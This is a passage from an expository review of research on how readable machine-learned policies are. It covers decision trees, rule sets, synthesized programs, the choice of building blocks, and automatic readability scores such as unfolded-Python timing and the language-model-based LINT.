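Experience mattered too, especially in the hardest task, which was to find an unusual property within a class of animals, such as being flightless among birds. Data-mining experts got 89% of these questions right, and students got 64%. The two groups did equally well at checking whether a tree agreed with a statement. A ranking based only on beginners, like the one that favours tables, may not hold for people who use trees at work.

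A short text can also be hard to apply. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) repeats a joke by the cartoonist Randall Munroe about directions that tell a driver to take every left turn except those onto prime-numbered highways and streets named after presidents. The directions are short, but a driver would probably prefer an ordinary list of turns.

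### What readers already believe

Fürnkranz and colleagues call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. For example, a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones is easy to apply, but nobody would believe it.

To test whether people find shorter rules more plausible, the researchers showed them pairs of rules that covered about the same number of cases. In one pair, a mushroom was edible if it smelled of anise, or else if it had broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores. The whole project collected 2,958 judgements from 390 people, and 1,002 of these judgements came from the basic test of length:

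| Subject of the rules | Correlation between length and plausibility |
|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 0.05 |
| Quality of life in cities | 0.20 |
| Films | −0.01 |
| Mushrooms | 0.37 |

A positive number means people tended to prefer the longer rule. Only the figures for cities and mushrooms differ significantly from zero, so people showed some preference for long rules on those two subjects and no preference for short rules on any subject.

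Part of this preference may come from the English word "and". If somebody invites "friends and colleagues" to a party, most people assume that a guest can be one without being the other. A reader who understands "and" this way in a rule will think each extra condition makes the rule apply to more cases, when it applies to fewer. The researchers therefore gave a second group extra test questions on the logical meaning of "and". The correlation disappeared for cities, falling from 0.20 to −0.03, but for mushrooms it fell only from 0.37 to 0.28.

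The extra questions also changed who took part. The share of people who failed the entry quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms, so the second group may have reasoned better. But if the word itself is the cause, the representation language affects what people believe. A tree shows "and" as one test below another, and Fürnkranz and colleagues suggest that people may prefer trees for this reason.

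Readers' knowledge of the subject can also reverse the effect of size. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that students in a study by Allahyari and Lavesson found larger models easier to understand for labour data, a subject they were expected to know about, and smaller ones easier for contact lenses, which were less familiar. They also describe a 1993 study by Kononenko, in which medical experts rejected the rules from a tree-learning algorithm as too short and preferred a method that gave a weight to every attribute of the patient. The weights also covered more of the facts that doctors consider relevant, which may explain the preference.

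Lage and colleagues used fictional aliens in their experiment, which keeps readers' prior beliefs out of it. This makes it easier to isolate the effect of the rules, but a doctor reading a real model can use medical knowledge to spot a mistake or remember a rule. An advantage found with aliens may therefore be larger or smaller in a hospital.

### Layout

Piltaver and colleagues also asked people to compare different versions of a tree. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated a coloured diagram 2.31 points above a plain-text version of the same tree. The advantage was smaller for a tree with 4 leaves over one with 10 (1.92 points) and for meaningful names over meaningless ones (1.54 points). These ratings are opinions, with one question for each comparison, and people had been using the same style of diagram throughout the survey, which probably raised its rating. Because both versions contained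 the same tree, a choice between trees and another language can't explain the gap.

In the highway experiment, the drawing may have contributed as much as the branches to the tree's advantage over prose. The program provides some evidence against this, because it had the same branches without a drawing, and the researchers reported no significant difference between it and the tree.

A larger experiment measured what layout does to performance. Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, recruited 338 people and gave all of them the same 18 rules for predicting the risk of a disease. Each person saw one of four layouts:

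- ordinary text, with the conditions of each rule running on in a line
- the same text in columns, with one column for each input
- small coloured graphics in columns
- text and graphics together in columns

The rules came from diabetes data. In a pilot, people had guessed answers from what they already knew about age and weight, so the researchers renamed the inputs after minerals such as calcium and magnesium.

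In one task, participants looked for the most common prediction among the rules that matched a person with, say, high calcium. This took over 40 seconds on average with ordinary text and 18 to 19 seconds less with each of the column layouts. In the other task, they started from a prediction and looked for the most common value of an input. Columns of text shortened this task by about 7 seconds and columns of graphics by about 11. Accuracy hardly changed in either task. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021), a companion paper, describes the effect of alignment as very strong and the effect of graphics as much more moderate.

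A saving of 18 seconds is about twice the time Lage and colleagues' participants lost when their rules grew from two lines to ten. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different, but it suggests that layout can easily hide an effect of language or be mistaken for one. A decision table is a set of rules with the inputs lined up, so if the business students had read their rules in columns, the tables might have had a much smaller advantage.

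Yuan and colleagues' questions, however, were about the rules as written. The most common prediction among 18 rules need not be the most common among patients, because one rule may cover thousands of people and another only a few. A different set of rules that makes the same predictions could even give a different answer. The experiment therefore shows that people can look things up faster in columns, which is only part of understanding a policy.

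### The total effect and the equal-length effect

A writer can line up rules, rename inputs or draw a tree without changing the language, so a fair comparison should give each language the best layout it allows. Length is different because it depends largely on the language. With nine warning lights, the linear formula fits on one line and the tree has 252 leaves. Comparing only trees and formulas of the same length leaves out this difference, which is the first thing a reader would notice.

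The total effect of choosing one language over another is the difference in how well people do when they read the same policies in both, at whatever length each language requires. The equal-length effect is the difference that remains when the two versions are the same length. Statisticians call length a mediator because the language affects the length, which in turn affects the reading time. Adjusting for length removes the part of the language's effect that occurs through length.

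The two effects can have opposite signs. In the following invented data, every line takes 2 seconds to read, and people need another 5 seconds to find their way into a tree and 10 to find their way into a program:

| Policy (invented data) | Lines as a tree | Seconds as a tree | Lines as a program | Seconds as a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| B | 10 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| C | 15 | 35 | 10 | 30 |
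| D | 20 | 45 | 10 | 30 |
| Average | 12.5 | 30 | 7.5 | 25 |

On average, people take 30 seconds with the trees and 25 with the programs, so the total effect of choosing trees is a loss of 5 seconds. But a five-line tree takes 15 seconds and a five-line program 20, and at ten lines the times are 25 and 30. At equal length, trees save 5 seconds. The two results fit together as follows:

total effect = equal-length effect + (seconds per line × extra lines) = −5 + (2 × 5) = +5

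A researcher who adjusted for length would find that trees are faster to read. But if a company then turned these four programs into trees, its staff would take 5 seconds longer on average to read them.

Another weakness of the equal-length comparison is that a tree and a program of the same length can express different policies. In the table, the only ten-line tree expresses policy B, while the ten-line programs express C and D. If C and D are full of odd exceptions and would be hard to follow at any length, the programs would seem slow to read because their policies are harder. Only policy A has the same length in both languages. An experimenter could study only policies like A, but this would leave out the policies for which the choice of language matters most. Padding the shorter program with redundant lines would equalize the lengths, but would test a program nobody would write.

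Booth and colleagues adjusted for the size of each formula, so their finding that logical form hardly matters is closer to an estimate of the effect of form when length is equal. Form could still have a large total effect when one form is far longer than another.

In principle, a researcher could estimate how much of the effect comes from length without a new experiment, by multiplying the number of extra lines by the time each line takes. The number of extra lines can be calculated mathematically, and Lage and colleagues report about 1.1 seconds per line for decision sets. But that figure may not apply to other languages. For trees, Piltaver and colleagues' results on depth suggest that an extra leaf adds very little time unless the reader has to pass through that part of the tree.

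Someone deciding how to present a policy needs the total effect, because readers will get the whole rendering, however long it is. That effect should be estimated from similar policies. In the invented data, the tree saves 5 seconds for policy A but adds 15 for policy D, so an average over all four policies would be misleading for both.

Suppose a hospital wants a triage rule that fits on a single card. A policy that is too long must be simplified and will lose some fidelity. The hospital needs to know which language people read best at that length, and how much fidelity the policy loses when it is cut to fit in each language.

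The equal-length effect also helps people who design learning algorithms, because Rudin's penalty on size doesn't specify how many rules should count as much as one leaf. For example, if a leaf takes half as long to read as a rule, an equal penalty on each would make the algorithm reject trees that people could read faster than the rules it chose.

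## Programs and the choice of building blocks

Ordinary trees and linear formulas have a fixed set of primitives, but somebody must choose the primitives of a programming language before a person or a machine can write a policy in it. A policy about the nearest car may take two lines if the language includes "find the nearest car" and eight if it doesn't. Whether people can read the resulting programs therefore depends partly on what the designer put into the language.

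### How a computer writes a policy

In program synthesis, a computer searches for a program that does a given job. To produce a policy this way, researchers choose a small programming language, have the computer search that language for a program that performs well, and give the code to people to read, check or edit.

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a simulated racing car with 29 sensors. Their language had arithmetic, if-then-else, and operations that fetch a past sensor reading or add up the last five. It allowed far too many programs for a computer to search, so they supplied a "sketch", a narrower grammar that fixes the general shape of the program. Their sketch required every branch to end in a PID controller, a standard engineering device that corrects an error according to its current size (proportional),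 its recent total (integral) and how fast it is changing (derivative).

The search started from a neural network that could already drive. The computer tried short programs, tuned their numbers to bring their actions close to the network's, and kept the one that earned the most reward on the track. It then let this program drive a lap, checked what the network would have done in each situation, and searched for a similar program that matched the network better. It repeated this until the reward stopped rising. The extra laps showed what the network would do in situations it never reached itself, such as when a clumsy program steers towards a wall. Without these laps, twelve hours of searching produced no program that could finish the race.

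The program for acceleration amounts to this:

```
if -0.001 < track_position < 0.001:  target = 0.44
else:                                target = 0.40
error = target - engine_speed
accelerate = 3.97 * error
           + 0.01 * (sum of the last five errors)
           + 48.79 * (change in error)
```

The program uses only two of the 29 sensors, and anyone with a calculator can apply it. Suppose the car is in the middle of the track and the last five engine speeds, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.38, 0.39, 0.40, 0.41 and 0.42. The latest error is 0.02, the five errors add up to 0.20, and the error has just changed by −0.01. The output is 0.079 + 0.002 − 0.488, or about −0.41. It is negative even though the engine is still below its target, because the program reacts much more strongly to the rise in engine speed than to its level. A control engineer might expect this from the size of the third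 number, but most other readers would need to work through an example.

On the easier of two tracks, the network took 54.3 seconds a lap and the program took 61.6. A program with a single PID controller and no branches was only 0.04 seconds slower than the one with branches. Without the sketch, the search again found no program that could finish. So on this track, nearly all of the program's performance came from the PID controller, which the researchers had supplied. Branches helped more on the harder track, where they saved about six seconds, but the program still took 2 minutes 39 seconds, compared with 1 minute 50 seconds for the network. Verma and colleagues say that the language and the sketch "characterize what we consider 'interpretable'". They did not test the programs on readers.

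In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) searched for programs using only reward, with no network to imitate. Their programs control Karel, a simple robot on a grid, and can use five ready-made perceptions such as `frontIsClear`. The researchers generated 50,000 random programs and trained a network to place them in an abstract space where programs with similar behaviour lie close together. They then searched this space for a program that solved the task. Grouping programs by behaviour helps because programs written differently can do the same thing, such as `repeat 2: move` and `move; move`.

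Trivedi and colleagues also asked people with a basic understanding of programming to improve some of the weaker programs. Three edits raised the reward by 97.1% on average, and five raised it by 125%. This is better evidence of understanding than a rating, because people had to find a fault and fix it. But nobody tried to repair the same policies written as trees or formulas, so we don't know whether code made the repairs easier.

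### How much of the credit belongs to the language

Researchers also favour programs because programs seem to handle unfamiliar situations better than networks do. Verma and colleagues' networks crashed on every new track, while their programs finished the race. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove more slowly, so they trained new networks with a reward that put less weight on speed. Thirteen of 30 networks learned the easier track, and of these, ten finished one new track and nine finished another. Only four of 15 learned the harder track, but all four finished both of its test tracks.

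In the Karel tasks, Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same local perceptions as the programs, plus a memory of its last action. After training on grids of at most 12 by 12, it solved the staircase and maze tasks on a 100 by 100 grid, as the programs had. On two other tasks at that size, it scored 1.00 on both, while the programs scored 0.21 and 0.45. An earlier, more complicated network with the same perceptions had mostly failed, so the simpler design and the memory mattered as well as the perceptions.

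These results are about performance, and driving well on a new track doesn't make a network easier to read. But they show that researchers can easily credit a language with a benefit that came from its building blocks or from the reward. `frontIsClear` helps a program partly by hiding the rest of the grid, and hiding the same information from a network can help it too.

A language model can now do the searching for programs. Rajabpour and colleagues used FunSearch, a system in which a language model proposes programs and a computer runs and scores them over many rounds, to find a way through a maze with few walls. After 21 rounds, the language model had written breadth-first search in Python, a textbook method that explores every cell one step away, then every cell two steps away, and so on. The program scored a perfect 1.00 on both small and large mazes, while the networks averaged about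 0.1. This was a single run, and the program assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells, which a real robot could not do.

Python is a general-purpose language, so nobody had to choose a few building blocks for this task. A programmer who knows breadth-first search can quickly recognize it in the code and predict what it will do in any maze. Someone who doesn't know the algorithm sees a loop and a list of cells, and would have to work out why the code finds the shortest route.

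### What a short program leaves out

Suppose a car should slow down when the nearest car ahead is slower than it is. If the language has a primitive for the nearest car, the policy is short:

```
if speed(nearest_car) < my_speed: slow_down
else: keep_speed
```

Without that primitive, the program has to find the car first:

```
gap = 1000
pace = 1000
for car in cars:
    if ahead(car) and distance(car) < gap:
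        gap = distance(car)
        pace = speed(car)
if pace < my_speed: slow_down
else: keep_speed
```

If we count each word, number and operator as one symbol and ignore punctuation, the short version has 8 symbols and the long one has 33. As with y > x, no ordinary decision tree can express the policy exactly.

Somebody wrote the 25 missing symbols when they built the language, and a reader of the short version needs to know roughly what they do, including whether `nearest_car` counts cars in the next lane and what happens on an empty road. A reader of the long version can work out the empty-road case from the starting value of 1000, since no car drives that fast and the program therefore keeps its speed. But they still can't tell whether cars in the next lane count, because `ahead` is a primitive too. Suppose a slow car is 10 metres ahead in the next lane and a fast one is 30 metres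 ahead in this lane. Two people who read the same line of code but have different ideas of "nearest" will make opposite predictions.

A primitive therefore makes the text simpler but requires the reader to know more. This is worthwhile if readers know the idea well, as most drivers know "the car in front", but not if they have to look the primitive up or wrongly think they know it. A designer could even add a primitive called `drive_well` and write the whole policy in one word. By the invariance theorem, primitives can shorten a policy by at most the length of their missing definitions, but those definitions can be much longer than the policy.

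Real languages for policies make the same trade. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, show two kinds of policy for a strategy game in which players gather resources, build and fight. This one, in Java, orders barracks to train light soldiers:

```
for (Unit u : pgs.getUnits())
  if (u.getType() == barracks
      && u.getPlayer() == player
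      && gs.getActionAssignment(u) == null)
    if (p.getResources() >= light.cost)
      train(u, light);
```

In a small language designed for the game, a similar instruction is:

```
for (Unit u)
  u.train(Light, Left, 100)
```

By the same count, the Java has 30 symbols and the game language has 8. The Java code checks that the unit is a barracks, belongs to the player and has nothing else to do, and that the player can afford the soldier. The game language handles such conditions automatically. It also has a rule, not written in the policy, that later instructions can't change a unit's action once it has one. Instructions that run earlier therefore take priority, and a reader who doesn't know this could easily misjudge the strategy.

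Bashir and colleagues propose an automatic score for the readability of programs. They also note that a neural network is itself a program, in a language whose operations add layers and nodes. Calling a policy a program is therefore very weak evidence that anyone can read it.

### Named sub-programs

A programmer can also define a new building block inside the program, which leaves the definition on the page. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, tested whether this helps readers. They used logic programs about family relations. This one, slightly reworded, defines a grandparent without using the word:

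```
p(X,Y) if father(X,Z) and father(Z,Y)
p(X,Y) if father(X,Z) and mother(Z,Y)
p(X,Y) if mother(X,Z) and mother(Z,Y)
p(X,Y) if mother(X,Z) and father(Z,Y)
```

A second version adds a helper, `p1`, which means "parent":

```
p(X,Y) if p1(X,Z) and p1(Z,Y)
p1(X,Y) if father(X,Y)
p1(X,Y) if mother(X,Y)
```

The researchers call such a helper an invented predicate because a learning algorithm can introduce it without anyone supplying the concept. But the algorithm can't give it a meaningful name, so readers see only `p1`.

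Muggleton and colleagues measure the size of a program by counting every occurrence of a relation or a variable. By this measure, the first version has 36 symbols and the second has 21. The difference grows quickly with the number of generations. For n generations, the program has 3(n + 1) × 2ⁿ symbols without the helper and 3(n + 1) + 12 with it. At five generations, that is 576 symbols against 30. But "grandfather" needs only two rules without the helper, so defining a parent makes that program slightly longer.

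Seventy-eight cognitive science students took part, all of whom had completed a course in logic programming. Each student saw four programs, two with the helper and two without, and answered seven questions about each. Half of the questions' difficulty could come from unfamiliar words, so some students saw `father` and `mother`, while others saw `q1` and `q2` and had to work out the meaning from the program and a family tree. The students also had to give each program a meaningful name, either before or after the other questions. The table gives the sizes of the programs and the average scores for both versions together, calculated from the group averages in the paper:

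| Relation | Symbols without helper | Symbols with helper | Average score out of 7 | Students who named it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 18 | 21 | 5.7 | 28 of 78 |
| Grandparent | 36 | 21 | 5.9 | 50 of 78 |
| Great-grandparent | 96 | 24 | 6.2 | 54 of 78 |
| Ancestor | 30 | 27 | 4.2 | 32 of 78 |

The helper made little detectable difference. It shortens the great-grandparent program to a quarter of its length, but students did better with it, by about 1.6 questions, only when the relations had meaningless names and the naming question came last. This result was only marginally significant (p = 0.09) and probably rests on about ten students per version. Scores on this program were also close to the maximum.

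Size doesn't explain the scores across programs either. Students did best on the great-grandparent program, which was the longest when written without the helper, and worst on the ancestor program, which was short in both versions. The ancestor program is recursive. It defines an ancestor partly in terms of an ancestor, so readers must apply the same rule repeatedly. However, everyone saw the programs in the same order, with "ancestor" last, so practice may have raised scores on the third program and tiredness may have lowered them on the fourth.

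Names had a clearer connection with understanding. Students who gave a program the right name answered between 1.0 and 2.7 more questions correctly than those who gave a wrong one. In a pilot with 16 computer science students, some wrote names for the relations in the margins before answering, although nobody had told them to. They had apparently translated the program into words they already knew. This fits the idea that a building block helps mainly when it matches something the reader already knows, but the strongest students may have been better at both naming and answering. A cleaner test would give one group the name "parent" and another group `p1`, with everything else the same.

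In a second experiment, Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as fictional chemistry. People could not work out the rule from examples, but they could apply it correctly when shown the rule a machine had learned. A written rule can therefore teach people something that examples alone don't, but the experiment didn't compare the same rule written in different languages.

### Explanations that made people play worse

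A machine-written rule can also do harm. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, taught people a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Players claim territories on three islands and win by holding a whole island or three of the same resource. The positions and winning lines correspond exactly to those of the original game, but few people would notice.

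The explanations relied on a primitive for counting pairs. A player has a pair when they hold two squares of a winning line and the third is empty. With this primitive, the rule for a win in two moves is roughly "Make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none." The opponent can block only one, so the player completes the other. Without the primitive, the rule becomes "Make a move after which your opponent can't win immediately, and you can win on your next turn whatever they reply." To apply that version, a player must imagine each reply and look for a winning answer to it.

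Everyone learned the rules of the game and what a pair is, then chose moves in 15 positions. During training, they chose moves in nine more and found out which were correct. One group also saw explanations in words and pictures, which the researchers generated from a machine-learned program. Finally, everyone faced rotated and reflected versions of the first 15 positions. The researchers measured the effect of an explanation as

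accuracy after training with explanations − accuracy after training without them.

A negative result means that people would have done better without the explanation. Ai and colleagues found that some explanations significantly improved play, while others made it significantly worse than practice alone.

To account for this, the researchers propose a "cognitive window" with two conditions. The first concerns learning. If a language has p relation names and m rule templates with at most j conditions each, the number of possible programs with n rules is at most

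(m × p^(1 + j))^n.

Ai and colleagues conjecture that an explanation does harm when this number is too large for the people concerned. By this formula, a new primitive increases the number of candidates for each rule but can reduce the number of rules needed. With four templates of two conditions each, there are 256 candidates per rule if there are four names and 500 if there are five. If the fifth name reduces a program from three rules to two, the total falls from about 17 million to 250,000, but if the program still needs three rules, the total rises to 125 million.

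Under the second condition, an explanation should help only if it takes less mental effort to apply than a solution built from the fewest primitives. The researchers estimate effort by adding up the symbols a person must keep in mind at each step, but they treat a primitive as a single step and ignore the work inside it. Counting pairs therefore adds little to their estimate, even though a player has to check up to eight lines on the board. The formula favours the shortcut partly because the researchers chose to treat this counting as one step.

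The harmful explanations show that a logically correct rule in plain words can leave people worse off. The experiment is weaker evidence about primitives, because both groups learned about pairs and the comparison was between having explanations and not having them. The first condition is hard to test, since the limit depends on how many rules a particular group can absorb, and researchers may only find that out by seeing where the group fails. A later paper, *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), keeps both conditions and infers from them that people will struggle with complex models and with models that can't provide abstract descriptions.

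### Building blocks that people already have

A primitive may help when it matches an idea that readers already have. Psychologists have looked for such ideas by asking which logical operations best predict how hard people find a new concept.

Suppose the mind had only one logical operation, "not both". Every other connective can be built from it. For example, "A and B" becomes "not both X and X", where X is "not both A and B". In such a mind, "not both" would be simpler than "both", so people should learn it faster. If the mind instead had "and", "or" and "not" as separate operations, "both" would be simpler. Each set of primitives gives its own ranking of concepts from easy to hard, which researchers can compare with how quickly people learn them.

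Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, compared sets of logical operations using large-scale experiments in which people learned concepts from examples. The set that best fitted people's guesses was rich rather than minimal. It allowed statements about "all" or "some" objects, but not about all or some properties of objects.

These results give designers a reason to include more connectives than logic requires, and to allow "every car ahead" instead of spelling it out car by car. But people in these experiments worked out the concepts themselves, and a connective people use naturally in thought may still be awkward to read. The experiments also don't cover specialized building blocks such as PID controllers, which people have to learn.

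### Trees rewritten as Python

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) introduces INTERPRETER, a system that imitates a trained network with an oblique decision tree, whose tests can involve either one input or the difference between two. It then writes the tree as a Python program of if-else statements and merges redundant branches. A typical test in the game Pong is `Player.y - Ball.y <= -0.59`, which compares the heights of the player's paddle and the ball.

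These programs depend on two building blocks: subtraction and, less visibly in the code, named objects with coordinates. On the Atari games, no tree without subtraction came close to the network's score, even with many tests, while programs of 64 nodes that used it matched or beat the network on six of eight games. Separate software extracts the named objects from the game's memory. If the program had to start from the pixels on the screen, `Ball.y` would need a long definition.

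Familiar names don't guarantee that a test makes sense. One line in the program for the submarine game Seaquest subtracts a submarine's horizontal position from a shark's vertical position. This is valid Python, but it is hard to say what the result means. INTERPRETER also learned a human expert's rule for fertilizing maize, which gives 27, 35 and 54 units of fertilizer at 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. The program reproduces the expert's actions exactly but uses five tests, one of which checks whether `nitrogen - days_planting` is below −17.5. Most people would probably prefer the expert's one-sentence version.

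The researchers also edited some programs by hand. Seaquest gives no reward for rescuing a diver, so the learned policy rarely brought one to the surface. After the researchers added two lines that make the submarine rise when it has a diver, it rescued at least one in 98.5% of cases, up from 18.6%. The Pong program partly followed the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, so it failed when the opponent stopped moving. Replacing `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y` in one test fixed this. These small edits worked well, but the researchers had built the system and knew what was wrong.

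To find out what others thought, Kohler and colleagues surveyed 19 machine-learning practitioners. Each person looked at four policies for Pong:

- polynomial equations with dozens of terms
- a very long list of numerical rules
- nine short logic rules with weights
- a Python program from INTERPRETER

Participants rated each one from 0 to 10 on how well they could see which inputs mattered, how well they could follow its decisions, how much they trusted it and how easily they could correct it. The Python program scored highest on all four.

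The survey shows that practitioners who see a short Python program beside pages of equations and rules would rather work with the Python. But it can't show that code is more readable than the other forms, because the four policies came from four different methods and differed in length, inputs and behaviour. Even the action names differed, with the Python program using `UP` and `DOWN` to move the paddle and the long list of rules using `LEFT` and `RIGHT`, with a note explaining that these meant down and up.

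The survey also didn't test understanding. Participants didn't have to predict a move or find a fault, and were told that they didn't need to read the policies carefully. Machine-learning practitioners also use Python regularly, so they are probably the readers most likely to favour it. In the highway experiment, where most people had no computing experience, participants rated the if-else program as the hardest form to use.

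Even with 19 participants, the survey could have tested the effect of form alone if everyone had seen policies from the same method. For example, the researchers could have shown each participant one Pong policy as a drawn tree and another of the same size as Python, swapped the forms for half of the participants, and asked which way the paddle would move in a series of positions.

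## Scores that need no human reader

A conclusive experiment might need about 275 readers per form, which few researchers can afford, so some compute a score instead. They either measure how much work a computer does to run a policy, or give the policy to a language model and test what the model can infer from it. A neutral score has to stay much the same when the common language or the language model changes, and it has to agree with how well people do.

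### Forty thousand policies in plain Python

Kohler and colleagues measured the computer's work for about 40,000 policies. They began with neural networks that others had trained on 16 tasks: eight classic control problems, such as landing a spacecraft, four simulated robots and four Atari games. They then distilled each network by training simpler policies to imitate it. These were linear policies, ordinary and oblique trees with 4 to 128 nodes, and small neural networks. In the methods that worked best, the simpler policy controlled the task and the network corrected it, much as in Verma and colleagues' search for racing programs.

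Programmers usually run such a policy by calling a software library. The line `action = policy.predict(s)` looks the same for a tree and a network, and the library does the rest out of sight. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfolded" each policy into a plain Python program that carries out every operation one after another. This is their unfolded linear policy for MountainCar, slightly shortened, with new variable names and the terms in a different order. In this task, a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley until it can climb the hill on the right:

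```
a =  0.575 + 0.969*s[0] - 30.830*s[1]
b = -0.630 - 0.205*s[0] + 22.592*s[1]
c =  0.054 - 0.763*s[0] +  8.237*s[1]
best = a; action = 0
if b > best: best = b; action = 1
if c > best: action = 2
```

Here `s[0]` is the car's position and `s[1]` is its velocity. Action 0 pushes the car left, 1 lets it coast and 2 pushes it right, and the program picks the action with the highest total. When the car stands still at −0.5, near the bottom of the valley, the totals are 0.09, −0.53 and 0.44, so the program pushes right. If the car is rolling left at 0.02 per step, the totals are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so the program pushes left.

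Kohler and colleagues then measured how long each program took to choose an action, as a proxy for how hard it is to trace one decision, and how many bytes it occupied, as a proxy for how hard it is to read the whole policy.

The two measures can rank the same models in opposite orders. Trees ran faster than neural networks, but a network could take up less space than a tree with a similar number of parameters. For example, suppose a network has eight inputs, two layers of four units and four outputs. It has 8 × 4 + 4 × 4 + 4 × 4 = 64 weights and uses all of them for every action. A balanced tree with 63 tests uses only six of them for each action, but reading the whole tree means reading 63 tests and 64 leaves.

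The best kind of policy also changed with the task. When Kohler and colleagues judged policies by reward and interpretability together, a neural network did best on the spacecraft-landing task LunarLander and a tree did best on the video game Pong, whichever measure they used. On LunarLander, simpler policies earned as much reward as complicated ones until they became too simple, while on Pong only fairly simple policies solved the game. None of the imitators solved the submarine game Seaquest, which has 180 inputs and 18 actions, so even a linear policy needs 180 × 18 = 3,240 weights.

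These results help an engineer choose a policy for a task. They are weaker evidence about the languages policies are written in, because the Pong tree and network imitated the same expert with different success and so were different policies. Nobody translated a single policy into all four forms and compared the scores.

### How well the scores hold up

Without unfolding, policies of the same kind got almost the same score even when their sizes differed greatly, probably because the fixed time needed to call the library outweighed the time spent on arithmetic. People distinguish between small and large trees, so Kohler and colleagues rejected the scores from the library versions. This is a good reason to unfold policies before timing them.

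The other checks are less demanding. Kohler and colleagues point out that trees score better than networks on running time, which matches older user studies, although those studies compared different models rather than one model in different forms. They add that networks can score better on size, as Lipton said they might. But if either order counts as a success, comparing trees with networks can't show that the method is wrong.

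Kohler and colleagues also compared their scores with verification time, which is how long software takes to prove that a policy never does something, such as pushing the craft downwards near the ground in LunarLander. They generated 500 random questions of this kind for each task and timed the proofs in which the answer was "never". Verification time rose steeply as networks became slower and larger, which fits the hardness results of Barceló and colleagues. However, Kohler's team timed only neural networks, because trees need different verification software. The check therefore supports ranking small networks above large ones, but it doesn't test how trees rank against networks, which is the comparison that calls for a common language.

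### Whether plain Python is neutral

A policy's score depends on how somebody writes it, even in plain Python. In the MountainCar program, only the differences between the three totals matter. We can therefore subtract `a` from all of them and compare the other two with zero:

```
b = -1.205 - 1.174*s[0] + 53.422*s[1]
c = -0.521 - 1.732*s[0] + 39.067*s[1]
best = 0; action = 0
if b > best: best = b; action = 1
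if c > best: action = 2
```

This version always chooses the same action as the other but needs four multiplications instead of six, so it should score better on both measures. With either version, a reader still has to work out that the numbers amount to roughly "Push the way the car is already moving, and coast when it is climbing fast on the right." Someone who has done so can predict the car far more easily than one would expect from the byte count.

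Unfolding also removes names. Replacing `s[0]` with `position` and `s[1]` with `velocity` in the original program adds four characters to each of the six mentions. The program becomes 24 bytes longer and so less interpretable by this measure, although most people would find it clearer.

Indentation has the same effect on a larger scale. Kohler and colleagues formatted their programs according to PEP 8, the standard Python style guide, which indents each level of nesting by four spaces. The balanced tree with 63 tests contains 3,600 spaces of indentation when written as nested if-else statements, while the whole 64-weight network would take only about 1,000 bytes. If the byte count includes these spaces, much of the network's size advantage comes from a layout meant to help people read the tree.

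The method also writes out loops in full. The program that finds the nearest car, in the section on building blocks, has 33 symbols, 16 of them inside the loop. With the loop written out for 20 cars, it has 333. A person reads the loop once and knows it covers every car, so the longer count exaggerates the work of reading the program. If the number of cars varies, the unfolded program also changes size from moment to moment. Kohler and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that policies with such loops need a better procedure. Until then, the method works best for trees, formulas and small networks, and less well for the programs people usually write.

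Running time, like a count of steps, assigns a difficulty to each operation. A processor multiplies 0.969 by −0.5 about as quickly as it checks whether −0.5 is less than −0.3, but a person may need paper for the multiplication. Running time therefore probably understates how much easier a tree is to trace by hand than a formula with awkward weights.

Plain Python is a sensible choice, and much fairer than timing one policy on a graphics card and another on an ordinary processor. But a common language that kept loops, names or array operations would give different scores, and Kohler and colleagues' experiments give no reason to think the rankings would stay the same.

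### Describing a program and rebuilding it

Bashir and colleagues use language models as readers instead. Their score, LINT, needs three copies of a language model, which in their experiments was GPT-4. The "explainer" receives a program and describes it in English. The "verifier" checks the description for programming jargon and asks for another if it finds any. The "reconstructor" sees only the description, along with the rules of the programming language, and tries to write the program again. The score of a set of n programs is

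LINT = (1/n) × sum of B(original program, rebuilt program),

where B measures how similarly the two programs behave, from 0 to 1. For a game-playing policy, B can be the share of situations in which both choose the same action.

The verifier is there to prevent cheating. Without it, the explainer could read out every weight of a neural network and the reconstructor could copy them down, even if neither understood anything.

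Bashir and colleagues tested LINT on pairs of C programs for ten simple tasks, such as computing factorials or sorting a list. Each pair contained an ordinary program and a winner of the International Obfuscated C Code Contest, whose entrants write deliberately baffling code. Every ordinary program scored 1.0 and every contest winner scored 0.0. This is a very easy test, since almost any measure of readability would tell the two groups apart.

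A finer test used policies for the strategy game with barracks and soldiers. Bashir and colleagues added useless lines that did not change how a policy played, then measured how often the rebuilt policy chose the same action as the original:

| Policies | No useless lines | Some | More |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 written by a computer | 94.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| 10 written by people | 98% | 92% | 85% |

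The scores fall as the clutter grows, as they should. The fall for the computer-written policies is larger than it looks, because two policies picked at random from that set already agree on 73.3% of actions. With the most clutter, rebuilding a policy from its description worked no better than picking another from the set at random.

This test is more relevant here than most because it holds the policy fixed while its text changes. But it compares tidy code with cluttered code in the same language. People wrote their policies in Java, while the computer wrote its policies in the small language designed for the game, so the higher scores for Java may come from the policies themselves, or from GPT-4 having been trained on a lot of Java. Bashir and colleagues warn that LINT may underrate a language the model wasn't trained on, and overrate a policy that only an expert player would understand.

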